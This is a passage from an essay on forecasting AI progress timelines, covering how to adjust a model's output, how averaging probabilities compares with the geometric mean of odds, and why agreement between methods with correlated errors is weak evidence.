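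Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. An explicit calculation can produce the same result. Suppose he has 80% confidence in the model, and would give 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 if it were wrong. His total is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% for 2030 and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% for 2035. Unlike "it feels too confident", this calculation lets readers assess whether 20% by 2030 is a sensible forecast for someone who has discarded the model.

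Lifland and Halstead both assumed that unknown factors would cause delay. That is sensible for an engineering project, where most surprises add time, but AI forecasters have more often expected too little progress than too much. The November revision also counts against that assumption, since it put an even more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. An adjustment for unknown errors should mostly widen the range in both directions, unless the forecaster has evidence about the direction of the errors.

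Forecasters can test whether their adjustments help by publishing the model's raw output next to the adjusted forecast, as the AI Futures Project does. Anyone can then score both once enough milestones have passed. Meehl wanted the same kind of tally from clinicians who overruled a formula.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

A forecaster who has one probability from a model and another from a person can also average them. The obvious method is to take the arithmetic mean, so 1% and 50% give 25.5%. Another is to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which for two forecasts is the square root of their product. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, so the result is √(1/99 × 1), or about 0.1, which is a probability of 9.1%.

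| Two forecasts | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% and 50% | 25% | 1.0% |

The choice matters mainly when one forecast is extreme. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have almost the same effect on an average of probabilities, but very different effects on the geometric mean, because the second is a hundredth of the first. The geometric mean is therefore the better method if the extreme forecaster has good reasons for such confidence. If she typed 0.01% just to mean "very unlikely", it gives a careless answer far too much influence. A forecast of exactly 0% also forces the geometric mean to zero.

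The two methods also fit different situations. If a forecaster believes that one of two models is correct and gives each an even chance, the laws of probability require averaging the models' probabilities, because the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 50%.

The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better than the average does. Updating both forecasts and then combining them should give the same answer as combining them first and then updating the result. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Their forecasts rise from 1% and 50% to 9.2% and 90.9%, which both methods combine to about 50%. If the forecasts are combined first, the geometric mean gives 9.1%, which also updates to 50%, but the average gives 25.5%, which updates to 77%.

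For the superforecasters in the tournament, the average of the model's 53% and their direct answer of 3.75% is 28%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 17%. Both calculations give the model and the direct answer equal weight, which is a larger judgement than the choice of formula. Either formula can also use unequal weights, which someone would have to choose.

Averaging the dates from different models can also mislead. Suppose one model puts a milestone between 2027 and 2029 and another puts it between 2037 and 2039. Averaging the dates gives 2032 to 2034, which is outside both models' ranges. Averaging the probabilities for each year keeps both possibilities, with half the probability in each range. Lifland and colleagues combine their methods this way, with weights that each forecaster chooses.

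### When several models agree

The August forecasts combined three ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident, since he had chosen the inputs without working out what dates they would give. Less than three months later, they revised all their forecasts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

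The three methods agreed in August, but their agreement tested only the threshold, which each method set in a different way. All three then used the same calculations for how fast effective compute grows and how much AI speeds up research, so their agreement did not test those calculations. METR's estimate for Anthropic contradicted the forecasts on the pace of progress, which was in the shared part of the model.

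The same people also developed the methods, and the revenue method shows how much room this left for their judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth. Revenue takes two years to rise a hundredfold at tenfold annual growth, and about two and a half at sixfold. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

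In such a case, agreement between the methods is weak evidence that they are right. Combining methods helps much less when their errors are correlated. If each of three methods has a typical error of two years, their average has a typical error of 1.2 years when the errors are independent, but 1.9 years when their correlation is 0.8, which is barely better than a single method. Forecasters cannot tell whether the errors are correlated from how close the answers are. If the methods have a typical shared error of two years and typical separate errors of only three months, their dates will nearly always agree closely but will often be years off.

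The November forecasts have the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Most pointed to 2027 and none to later than mid-2028, but many relied on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. Two of the calculations, the extrapolation of reported uplift and one version of the uplift gained per ECI point, used staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them.

Tadepalli doubts those reports. He calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of about 1.3. This comparison understates the effect of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but that is unlikely to explain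 the whole difference between 1.3 and 7. If the reports are inflated, both calculations that use them are wrong for the same reason.

A forecaster can test for this dependence by changing one assumption at a time and counting how many methods give a different forecast. If halving the reported uplift shifts the dates from two methods, those methods should not count as separate confirmation of each other. Evidence from another source also helps, even when it is less precise. Naam's figures on ordinary work at OpenAI and Google suggest slower progress. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models in late 2026, although its research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. Such evidence may make the forecasts agree less, but it tests assumptions that another extrapolation of Anthropic's data would not.
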